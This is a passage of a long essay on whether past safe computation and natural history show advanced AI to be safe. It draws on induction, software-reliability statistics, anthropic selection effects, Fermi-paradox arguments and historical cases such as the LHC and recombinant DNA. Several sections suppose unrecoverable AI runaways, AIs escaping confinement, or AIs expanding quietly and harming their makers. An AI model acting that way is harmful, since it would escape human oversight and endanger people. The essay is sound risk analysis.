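Nobody has measured such a trend in the risk of disaster. METR's time horizons show a steep rise in capability, but capability and danger need not rise together. Airliners became faster and safer over the same decades, and better safeguards could likewise make new AI models less dangerous than old ones, in which case the rule of three would be too pessimistic. Whether the risk is rising or falling, we would have to know the trend before we could use the record, and a record without disasters can't reveal it.

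Without a trend, researchers can estimate the chance of something nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested a method for doing this on 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset. The researchers drew 3,000 sessions at random and calculated an upper limit on the chance that another draw would reveal a new kind of failure. They had the whole collection, so they could compare the limit with the true value, and they repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The method assumes that the next session comes from the same fixed collection, so it doesn't cover next year's AI models, which don't come from a collection that exists today.

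### The chicken and the emeralds

Bertrand Russell made a similar point without statistics in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. If the chicken used Laplace's rule, its estimate of the chance of being fed the next morning would rise with every feeding until the day it died, reaching 101/102, or 99%, after 100 days.

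Defenders of induction can point out that the chicken's predictions were right every time but one. Whether that is a good record depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does, and the chicken died the one time it was wrong. It also didn't know why the man was feeding it. If it had known he was fattening it to eat, it would have taken each meal as a sign that its death was closer.

The reasons behind a clean record matter more than its length. We trust a calculator because its circuits can only do arithmetic, and that won't change. Early machine learning systems were harmless partly because they couldn't carry out a long attack, and that reason doesn't apply to systems that can.

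Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) showed that a uniform record supports more than one prediction. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Goodman proposed preferring words like "green" that people have long used to make successful predictions.

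The record of past AI systems is consistent with both "AI systems are safe" and "AI systems are safe until they can work alone for a month". The second claim is less contrived than "emeralds are grue" (green if first examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue), because a date has no effect on an emerald's color, while the ability to work alone plausibly affects how much harm a system can do. This makes the claim worth considering but doesn't make it true. People need a reason to predict disaster at a particular threshold or to expect no threshold at all.

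### How much testing engineers would need

Premise 4 became a practical problem for engineers when computers began to control aircraft, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10^10 hours, so testers with one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

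The two NASA researchers found no good shortcut. One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but for one program, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If the versions fail independently, the combined system is far more reliable than any one of them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

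R-BED shows how to reason about safeguards without assuming that they fail independently. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, they could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of cases. We can't multiply the rates to get 0.01% unless we have evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli warn that tests with no joint failures are weak evidence of independence. If two versions of a program failed together once every 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

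Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, measured the record in hours and got a result much like Laplace's. If we start with no particular beliefs about a program and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so we would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before we could give it an even chance of running for a billion more.

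Strong prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the person had to put that chance between 46% and 50% before the test.

The requirement for AI could be just as demanding. Suppose developers train 1,000 capable models a year, and we want the chance of an unrecoverable runaway over the next century to be less than 1%. The chance per model must then be below about one in 10 million. By the rule of three, establishing this would take 30 million models without a runaway, which would take 30,000 years to train at that rate.

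In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their earlier message still held, though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common view that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence people can gather about it.

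### Adding other evidence to a clean record

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean record with other evidence. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires only partial beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. The method uses the set that gives the least reassuring answer, so its conclusion holds for all the others.

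In a simple case, an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some larger number b. The least favorable beliefs put all of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above b. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

An assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 needs about 1,730 clean trials to become 95% confident that it is at most one in 1,000. The exact version of the rule of three requires 2,995. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3,270, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method can make testing self-driving cars feasible if people already have fairly high confidence in the car.

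The method can also apply a record to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Given these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer scenarios without one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor still isn't sure that summer is no worse. By the same reasoning, the enormous totals in premise 1 couldn't make up for doubts about whether past computation resembles AI.

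To use the method for AI, we would first need grounds for confidence other than the clean record, or we would be counting the record twice. Researchers might get them by studying a model's internal workings or by testing whether it can escape confinement. High confidence would still be hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) analyzed a seven-element part of an argument that an AI system was safe. For 95% confidence in all seven elements together, each needed 99.3%.

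We would also need reason to think that a new model is no worse than the old ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a change of season with the same car, and leave changes to its software for later work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites research that allows the car to change but assumes that the changes are improvements, which is the point in dispute for AI. The record must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad found that records which don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when people try to use them cautiously.

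Aircraft certification shows how a modest record can be useful. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how a new type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights, though the fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. Regulators can't be confident about all of those flights in advance, but they can be confident enough about a small fleet for six months. If those six months pass without a failure, regulators have grounds for allowing a larger fleet for the next six.

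AI developers could release a model in the same way, starting with a few users and strict limits on what the model can do. Each stage would supply evidence for the next only if the model stayed the same and the conditions changed little, as under the "proven in use" rule. Any failure would also have to be small enough to recover from.

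## Whether we could have observed a disaster

The rule of three assumes that any past disaster would appear in the record. This is a safe assumption about aircraft parts, because somebody is left to find the wreckage. But an event that kills everyone, or prevents anyone from evolving, leaves nobody to record it. So people would find no such event in their own past, however often it happened elsewhere.

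### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) studies how this observation selection effect distorts estimates of natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. In its simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it.

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. People then live on 550 planets, and on 50 of these, or one in 11, they have the catastrophe in their past. If they used this frequency as their estimate of P, they would get 9.1%, which is 5.5 times too low. In general, the chance that people find a catastrophe in their past is

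PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

and the true probability is higher by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. For rare catastrophes, this factor is close to 1/Q. If nobody ever survives, Q is zero and everyone finds a clean record, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't give us any confidence in our estimates of such events.

The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could observe. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here to look. These missing histories bias our estimate of a hazard's frequency only if the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and our estimate relies mainly on records from Earth. Astronomers can partly avoid the bias by counting the asteroids that now cross Earth's orbit instead of old craters.

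### The date at which Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had earlier looked for evidence that is free of this bias. They wanted to know how often catastrophes unrelated to human activity sterilize a planet. One item on their list was annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonizing robots, which would be an unrecoverable runaway that began with someone else's computers. Their argument has four steps:

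1. Suppose catastrophes strike at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. A region of space then escapes them for t years with a probability of e^(−t/τ).
2. If τ is short, few regions escape for long, so most observers should find that their planet formed early in the history of the universe.
3. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the big bang, which is fairly late.
4. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would find themselves on a planet that formed so late. For τ below 1.1 billion years, the share would be under 0.1%.

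They concluded that such catastrophes sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that the calculation in step 2 wrongly treats each planet as at risk from the big bang onward, including the billions of years before it formed. If the risk starts only when a planet forms, planets that form early and late have the same chance of lasting until observers evolve, so we can't infer the risk from Earth's date of formation.

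The method still works for a catastrophe that also prevents new planets from forming. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Robots would probably not qualify, because Kent thinks they would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait ages where a new one might form. Tegmark and Bostrom also exclude disasters that require human technology, so even if their limit were correct, it wouldn't cover our own AI.

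### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that we don't need to correct for the shadow. Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it leaves out the evidence that our survival provides.

To see why, suppose people know that Q is 0.1 and that their planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, and they survived it. They want to compare the possibility that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with the possibility that it is 1/11, the frequency they observe.

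| Evidence | Its probability if P = 1/2 | Its probability if P = 1/11 | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a single eruption suggests that the danger is greater than the record implies. But a planet with frequent eruptions would probably not have survived 11 periods, and this far outweighs the effect. A coin that landed heads once in 11 flips would give the same total of 72 to 1, even though nobody's survival depends on the coin.

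Thomas compares survivors of catastrophes with people who live to 100. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians whether or not the diet works. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

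Thomas argues that we resemble the people picked in their youth by imagining a Martian who learns Earth's whole history. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's eruptions, so she can take the record at face value. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence about eruptions, so should reach the same conclusion. The only difference is that each knows whether they are the human or the Martian, which has no bearing on volcanoes.

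This comparison works partly because the Martian is Earth's neighbor and didn't choose which planet to study. If she had searched the galaxy for an inhabited planet, she would have found a survivor whether eruptions were common or rare, just as the researcher would have found centenarians.

### How the rule changes the answer

What we may infer from our own existence determines whether we are more like a planet picked at the start or one found by searching for survivors. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain the two main rules for this inference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how the coin landed.

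Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers called your reference class. If the class includes everyone in the rooms, you were certain to be in the first ten after heads but had only a 1% chance after tails, so you should be about 99% confident of heads.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Learning the number cancels that advantage, leaving heads and tails at 50% each.

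To apply the rules to survival, we can use numbers from *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a forum post about the cold war. It gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving the cold war if the nuclear risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low, and treats high and low risk as equally likely beforehand. It also treats each possible history as a separate universe. Even under self-sampling, survival then favors low risk by 90 to 1 and leaves a 1.1% chance that the risk was high.

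The answer can change if the universe contains many planets that face the same danger. Suppose the same number of people live before the danger on every planet, and as many again live after it wherever anyone survives. If we find ourselves living after the danger, the odds are:

| Rule | Odds in favor of low risk |
|---|---|
| Match confidence to the known chances (Thomas) | 90 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 90 to 1 |
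| Self-sampling from everyone | 48 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after the danger | 1 to 1 |

For recent dangers, only the last rule makes survival worthless as evidence. That rule is hard to defend in these cases, because people in 1950 could ask how risky the cold war would be, and there is no obvious reason to leave them out of the reference class. But if the danger came before anyone had evolved, all observers live after it, so self-sampling from everyone also gives odds of 1 to 1, and survival is no evidence of safety.

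Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because we would otherwise be unusually early members of it. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends self-indication as a way to avoid this conclusion. But self-indication also has strange results, such as requiring us to be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if we give that any chance at all.

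Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids the doomsday argument by using a version of the philosopher David Lewis's principle that we should usually match our confidence to the known chances. People already reason this way about coins and dice, which counts in the principle's favor, but Thomas expects others to dispute his use of it here. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still treats the choice of a reference class as a problem for inferences about life elsewhere.

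### How hard intelligence is to evolve

This disagreement matters for what we can learn from human evolution. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or it may take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

Shulman explains in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that we wouldn't expect to see sonar in animals on Earth if it were extremely hard to evolve. But intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

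If only one in a million planets with life produced intelligence, producing it reliably would take about a million times as much search as estimates like Cotra's evolution anchor suggest. Skeptics about AI risk can't assume that intelligence is this rare, and people who worry about AI can't assume that a search as long as Earth's would usually produce a general problem-solver.

If we started out undecided between easy and hard evolution, self-indication would make the easy case 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because the easy case predicts far more planets with observers like us. No realistic evidence from biology could overcome such odds, which is a reason to distrust the rule. Under self-sampling, we have to look for facts about evolution that our existence didn't guarantee.

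One such fact is that complex animal minds evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use independently, as have crows and elephants, whose branches separated from ours later. We would be here even if only our own branch had become intelligent, so the intelligence of the other branches suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a mind like a crow's doesn't take extraordinary luck.

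Luck could still have mattered at other stages. The shared ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, and nervous systems themselves may have been very unlikely to evolve. The step from a crow's mind to a human's happened only once, but it may still be fairly easy, since the first species to take it could prevent others from following. Humans may have done this by becoming the dominant tool-users.

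Timing is also informative. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagines people with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, they must have opened it within the hour. They will have spent about the same time on each hard lock, and the time left at the end will tend to be similar too.

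If intelligence required several such hard steps, each normally taking longer than a planet stays habitable, we should see the same pattern. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion. The chance that all n hard steps would be finished this early, on a planet where they all succeed in time, is about

(4.5 / 5.6)^n.

The probability is 21% for seven hard steps but only about one in 50,000 for 50. So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

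The timing of our evolution limits the number of hard steps it could have required but not their difficulty, so a single step could still be astronomically unlikely. The timing is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves as Earth's first technological species after 4.5 billion years.

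AI developers already have computers and don't need to evolve cells, so the most relevant part of the record is probably what happened after nervous systems evolved. Evidence from other animals and from timing suggests that evolution needed little luck from that point, at least to reach crow-level intelligence. This is some evidence against the view that search almost never produces capable minds.

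### Evidence from the sky

The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if AI can take over on Earth, it has probably done so in countless other places. An AI that kept growing would eventually make stars brighten, dim or disappear in ways that natural physics doesn't explain. Nobody has seen this, so the author infers that something stops the growth first, unless humanity is unique.

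A commenter replied that astronomers haven't seen any civilizations that kept control of their AI either. If technological life is rare, that explains both absences, and we learn little about what AI does once somebody builds it.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows why the rarity of civilizations is more plausible than it may seem. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. The paper gives a simplified example with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if we keep the full range for each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%, because some combinations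 of values are very low.

With more realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues calculate a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering the lack of alien signals. Taking that lack into account raises these chances to 53–99.6% and 39–85%, depending on what we think it rules out. Most of the increase comes from lowering the estimate of how often life begins, and very little from lowering the estimate of how long civilizations last. The result depends on enormous uncertainty about the origin of life. If past steps like the origin of life were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude, we could learn more from the lack of signals about what happens to civilizations later.

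If we are alone in the observable universe, nobody on its billions of other planets has ever built a computer, so the absence of visible disasters there is no evidence that advanced AI is safe.

The faster an AI expands, the less time we have to see it before it arrives. Suppose it starts D light-years away and spreads at a fraction b of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after D years and the AI itself after D/b years, so we could see it only during the last fraction 1 − b of its travel time. At 99% of the speed of light, an AI that started a billion light-years away would be visible for about 10 million years before it arrived. At half the speed of light, it would be visible for a billion years.

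In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and his coauthors call civilizations "grabby" if they spread quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. They argue that observers can see an empty universe only if they evolve before grabby civilizations arrive. We could therefore see an empty sky even if grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe.

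The forum post objects that our local group of galaxies contains over a trillion stars, many of them as old as the Sun. A grabby civilization that began anywhere in it would have reached us by now, unless it began very recently. This is a good objection if our survival counts as evidence, as it does under Thomas's rule. Under self-sampling, the objection loses its force if grabby civilizations prevent new observers from evolving, because observers like us would then evolve only in places those civilizations haven't reached. Even if accepted, the objection shows only that nearby expansion is rare, and rare technological life would explain that too.

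A dangerous AI would not necessarily be visible to us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand quietly, so a lack of bright, galaxy-wide civilizations wouldn't rule them out. An AI could also irreversibly harm its makers without leaving their planet.

Skeptics have a better argument if they accept self-indication. That rule favors explanations for the absence of visible aliens in which many civilizations reach our stage but something stops them later. Powerful AI is unlikely to be that obstacle, because it could probably cross space more easily than its makers. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that we should therefore be less confident that AI will become capable of interstellar travel. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strength of this argument depends on how plausible we find other obstacles, such as space travel being impossible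 for anyone.

### How much each version loses

Breaches and contained runaways leave almost everyone alive, so selection effects don't hide them. If people were looking for these events, we can take both their absence before a given date and their presence after it as evidence, without discounting either. This applies to the Morris worm, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the quiet years between them.

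An unrecoverable runaway need not kill everyone, so the amount of evidence lost to the shadow depends on what share of runaways leave anyone to keep records. After 1,000 trained models without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk per model is 0.3% before correcting for the shadow. If one in ten runaways leaves survivors, correcting fully raises the limit to about 2.9%. If none leaves survivors, the record gives no limit. Under self-indication or Thomas's rule, the limit stays at 0.3%.

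People were alive before the first computer, so much of this evidence usually still counts even under the self-sampling assumption. The anthropic shadow therefore only slightly weakens the software and machine learning versions of the argument. The problems with counting trials and comparing systems matter more.

The version of the argument that relies on nature can lose much more of its evidential support. If some natural process had run out of control two billion years ago and ended the line that led to us, nobody would be on Earth to observe that it had happened. The absence of such an event is good evidence that it is rare under self-indication or Thomas's rule, but it is no evidence either way under self-sampling if there are many planets like ours. Defenders who cite billions of years of harmless natural computation therefore need to show that self-sampling is the wrong rule.

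## Earlier arguments that nature had already run the experiment

Scientists have several times defended a new experiment by arguing that nature had already performed it without harm. The disputes about particle colliders and genetically altered bacteria are old enough for us to compare this reasoning with what happened. Natural nuclear reactors and mirror-image bacteria show how this reasoning can fail.

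### Cosmic rays and colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The LHC Safety Assessment Group replied in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the atmosphere at higher energies for billions of years. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano estimated in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) that the Earth has experienced about 10^22/A such collisions, where A is the number of protons and neutrons in each cosmic-ray nucleus. Even if all the nuclei were iron, with A = 56, this would be about 1,800 times the 10^17 collisions they expected at the LHC.

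The Earth's survival doesn't settle the question, because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole it created would keep moving fast and might pass straight through the planet. The LHC's beams collide head-on, which could leave a black hole slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at neutron stars and white dwarfs, which are far denser than the Earth and could trap a fast black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the dispute, explains that the magnetic fields of neutron stars may slow cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison, and that only some white dwarfs are suitable. The suitable ones have survived, and this evidence avoids the anthropic shadow because people would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed white dwarfs elsewhere.

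### Davis, Sinsheimer and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. In the DNA Learning Center's *Bridging evolutionary barriers*, the biologist Robert Pollack recalls his concern about Janet Mertz's plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into such a bacterium. He asked her whether the bacterium might settle in people's intestines and give them tumors. Researchers voluntarily put off some experiments in 1974. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that prohibited some kinds of work and required precautions for others.

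Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, thought the public had little to fear. Davis (1986), in *Storm Over Biology*, reprints his papers from the dispute, which argue as follows:

1. Bacteria can take up loose DNA from their surroundings. Those in the gut constantly meet DNA from dying cells of the gut lining, and those in corpses meet much more.
2. *E. coli* can take up DNA after damage to its outer layers. Davis guessed that this damage occurs by chance in between one cell in 10^5 and one in 10^10.
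3. DNA from an unrelated species rarely becomes part of the bacterium's own. Similar accidents inside bacteria happen at rates of 10^-6 to 10^-9.
4. But the world's people excrete about 10^22 bacteria a day, so bacteria with human genes have almost certainly appeared many times in the last million years.
5. If these hybrids survived well, biologists would find pieces of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*. They hadn't found any.

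In a 1977 lecture, printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, he said "evolution has already had a crack at the problem".

Davis admitted that his argument didn't lead to a reliable number. If we multiply his figures anyway, and assume that every damaged cell takes up some DNA, we get between 1,000 and 100 billion hybrids a day. He estimated that a mammalian cell contains about a million genes' worth of DNA, so even at the lowest rate, any given gene would enter a bacterium about once every three years. Over a million years this would happen many times, although far fewer people were alive for most of that period.

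The numbers are much less reassuring for combinations. Davis conceded that researchers who join DNA from several sources may produce something that could not have arisen in nature in one step. If a dangerous hybrid needs two pieces of foreign DNA that enter the same cell independently, the chance per cell is the square of the chance for one piece. At Davis's highest rates there would be about one such hybrid a day, but at his lowest there would be one every 27 trillion years. The true rate would be higher if bacteria with the first piece multiplied before the second arrived, but nature's trials would still cover single changes far better than combinations.

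Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), objected that the experiments did something nature had not done. Time's *Doomsday* reports his fear of breaching an "evolutionary barrier" between different kinds of creatures. Davis thought he was mainly worried about gene exchange between bacteria and higher organisms, which might have dangerous, unforeseeable long-term effects. In a 1990 Caltech oral history, Sinsheimer still held that researchers were not recombining DNA the way cells do. His objection was also partly ethical. The Spectator (1975) quotes him asking whether people want to assume "the basic responsibility for life on this planet".

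Another critic, the Harvard biologist George Wald, objected to the speed of the new technique. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), he contrasted it with three billion years of evolution, which he called exceedingly slow and painful.

Even a supporter's evidence could help Sinsheimer. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, thought that plasmids, small separate pieces of DNA, had not carried genes between bacterial species on a wide scale. He reasoned in *The Manipulation of Genes* that the common species would otherwise not have kept their characteristics largely intact. But Davis could explain the same fact by saying that transfers had happened often and the hybrids had died out, so we can't tell from the absence of hybrids in nature whether they failed or never existed.

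Davis therefore also argued that natural selection would cause hybrids to fail. A bacterium's genes have to work together, so a foreign gene will usually slow its growth, and faster-growing competitors will soon replace it. Davis compared adding such a gene to putting a car part in a watch. In his view, barriers between species prevent matings that would produce "monstrosities, unable to survive, rather than monsters, able to take over". He also noted that *E. coli* shares the gut with the bacterium that causes tetanus and has no doubt exchanged genes with it, but that nobody had detected a strain of *E. coli* that makes tetanus toxin.

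He made an important exception for bacteria that pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance, which can do very well when people begin to use the antibiotic widely. A hybrid's past success or failure is therefore evidence only about how it fares in the conditions where it had to compete.

Davis also considered the possibility that natural hybrids cause disease without anyone noticing. He argued that laboratories could then add little to the problem, because they work on a scale a billion times smaller. Here he assumed that laboratory hybrids resemble natural ones, and he conceded that natural hybrids may not have been harmless.

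He applied the argument mainly to "shotgun" experiments, which transfer random fragments of mammalian DNA, and agreed with NIH's ban on putting genes for potent toxins or the DNA of tumor viruses into *E. coli*. He also thought an infected laboratory worker was a much more realistic danger than an epidemic.

### What the later record vindicated

In a 1977 talk printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the biochemist Maxine Singer said there was no sign that any experiment had produced a hazardous organism. She added that, apart from certain experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance, nobody knew whether the recombinant DNA technique could produce one. Berg (1995) recalls that even scientists knew little at the time about cells with foreign genes.

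Almost half a century later, Davis's conclusion looks right for the bacteria he was defending. Laboratories worldwide have put foreign genes into *E. coli*, and companies have used such bacteria to make human insulin since the 1980s. These bacteria have caused no known epidemic. In his 1986 notes, Davis added that biologists had discovered DNA transfer between bacteria and higher organisms in nature, which he thought strongly contradicted Sinsheimer.

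That discovery shows that genes can cross Sinsheimer's barrier, but not that any particular laboratory combination had occurred before. The experiments' safety record doesn't show that a combination had occurred before either, because it has several other explanations. Foreign genes may burden the bacteria that carry them, as Davis argued, whether or not nature had tried the combination. The bacteria were also weak. K12, the usual laboratory strain, soon disappeared from the intestines of volunteers who swallowed large amounts of it. For work with mammalian DNA, NIH required an even weaker strain, of which fewer than one cell in 10^8 survived for 24 hours in conditions like those in the gut. The guidelines also kept researchers from doing the experiments that worried people most.

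The outcome therefore supports Davis's conclusion more than his claim that nature had already run the experiment. He made a similar point in 1986, when he wrote that neither the lack of illness nor the tests on volunteers could guarantee that the next new recombinant wouldn't survive and spread. He put more trust in the principles of evolution and epidemiology, which explain why a hybrid should do badly.

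His conclusion also does not apply to everything people can make by moving genes. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a mouse immune gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some that the researchers had vaccinated.

### Uranium at Oklo

In 1972, the head of France's atomic energy commission announced that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as a nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction can keep going only if each split causes, on average, at least one more. This average is called k.

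Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is now uranium-235. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split a nucleus, but according to *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, k can't exceed 0.838 in a uniform mixture of water and today's natural uranium. Two billion years ago, less of the uranium-235 had decayed, so it made up about 3.7% of the total and k could reach about 1.3.

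*Varying constants, Gravitation and Cosmology* (2010) reports that a single zone at Oklo split 1,800 kilograms of uranium-235 over 850,000 years. The Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram. Someone who looked only at totals could say that as much fission as in 1,800 such bombs had already happened in nature without an explosion.

Oklo is no evidence that a bomb is safe. Its estimated power was only 10 to 50 kilowatts, at most about that of a small car's engine. Its reaction depended on water, and heat drove the water off, which slowed the reaction. The uranium in a bomb is typically 80 to 90% uranium-235, and the bomb's mechanism brings it together so quickly that the reaction can grow without water and finish in roughly a millionth of a second. Natural uranium has never been nearly that rich. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (2014) puts the share of uranium-235 at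 no more than 17% even when the solar system formed.

Oklo also shows how easily people can overlook what nature has done. Before 1972, a person could have said in good faith that people had built the first nuclear reactor on Earth. The chemist Paul Kuroda had calculated in 1956 that rich uranium deposits could once have sustained a chain reaction, but finding one seemed very unlikely at the time. Ore with slightly too little uranium-235 led to the discovery. Scientists have now identified sixteen natural reactors, according to *Fundamental constants* (2024).

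### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, as Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* explains. A mirror bacterium would be made of the mirror images of all these molecules. Nobody has found one in nature or made one in a laboratory.

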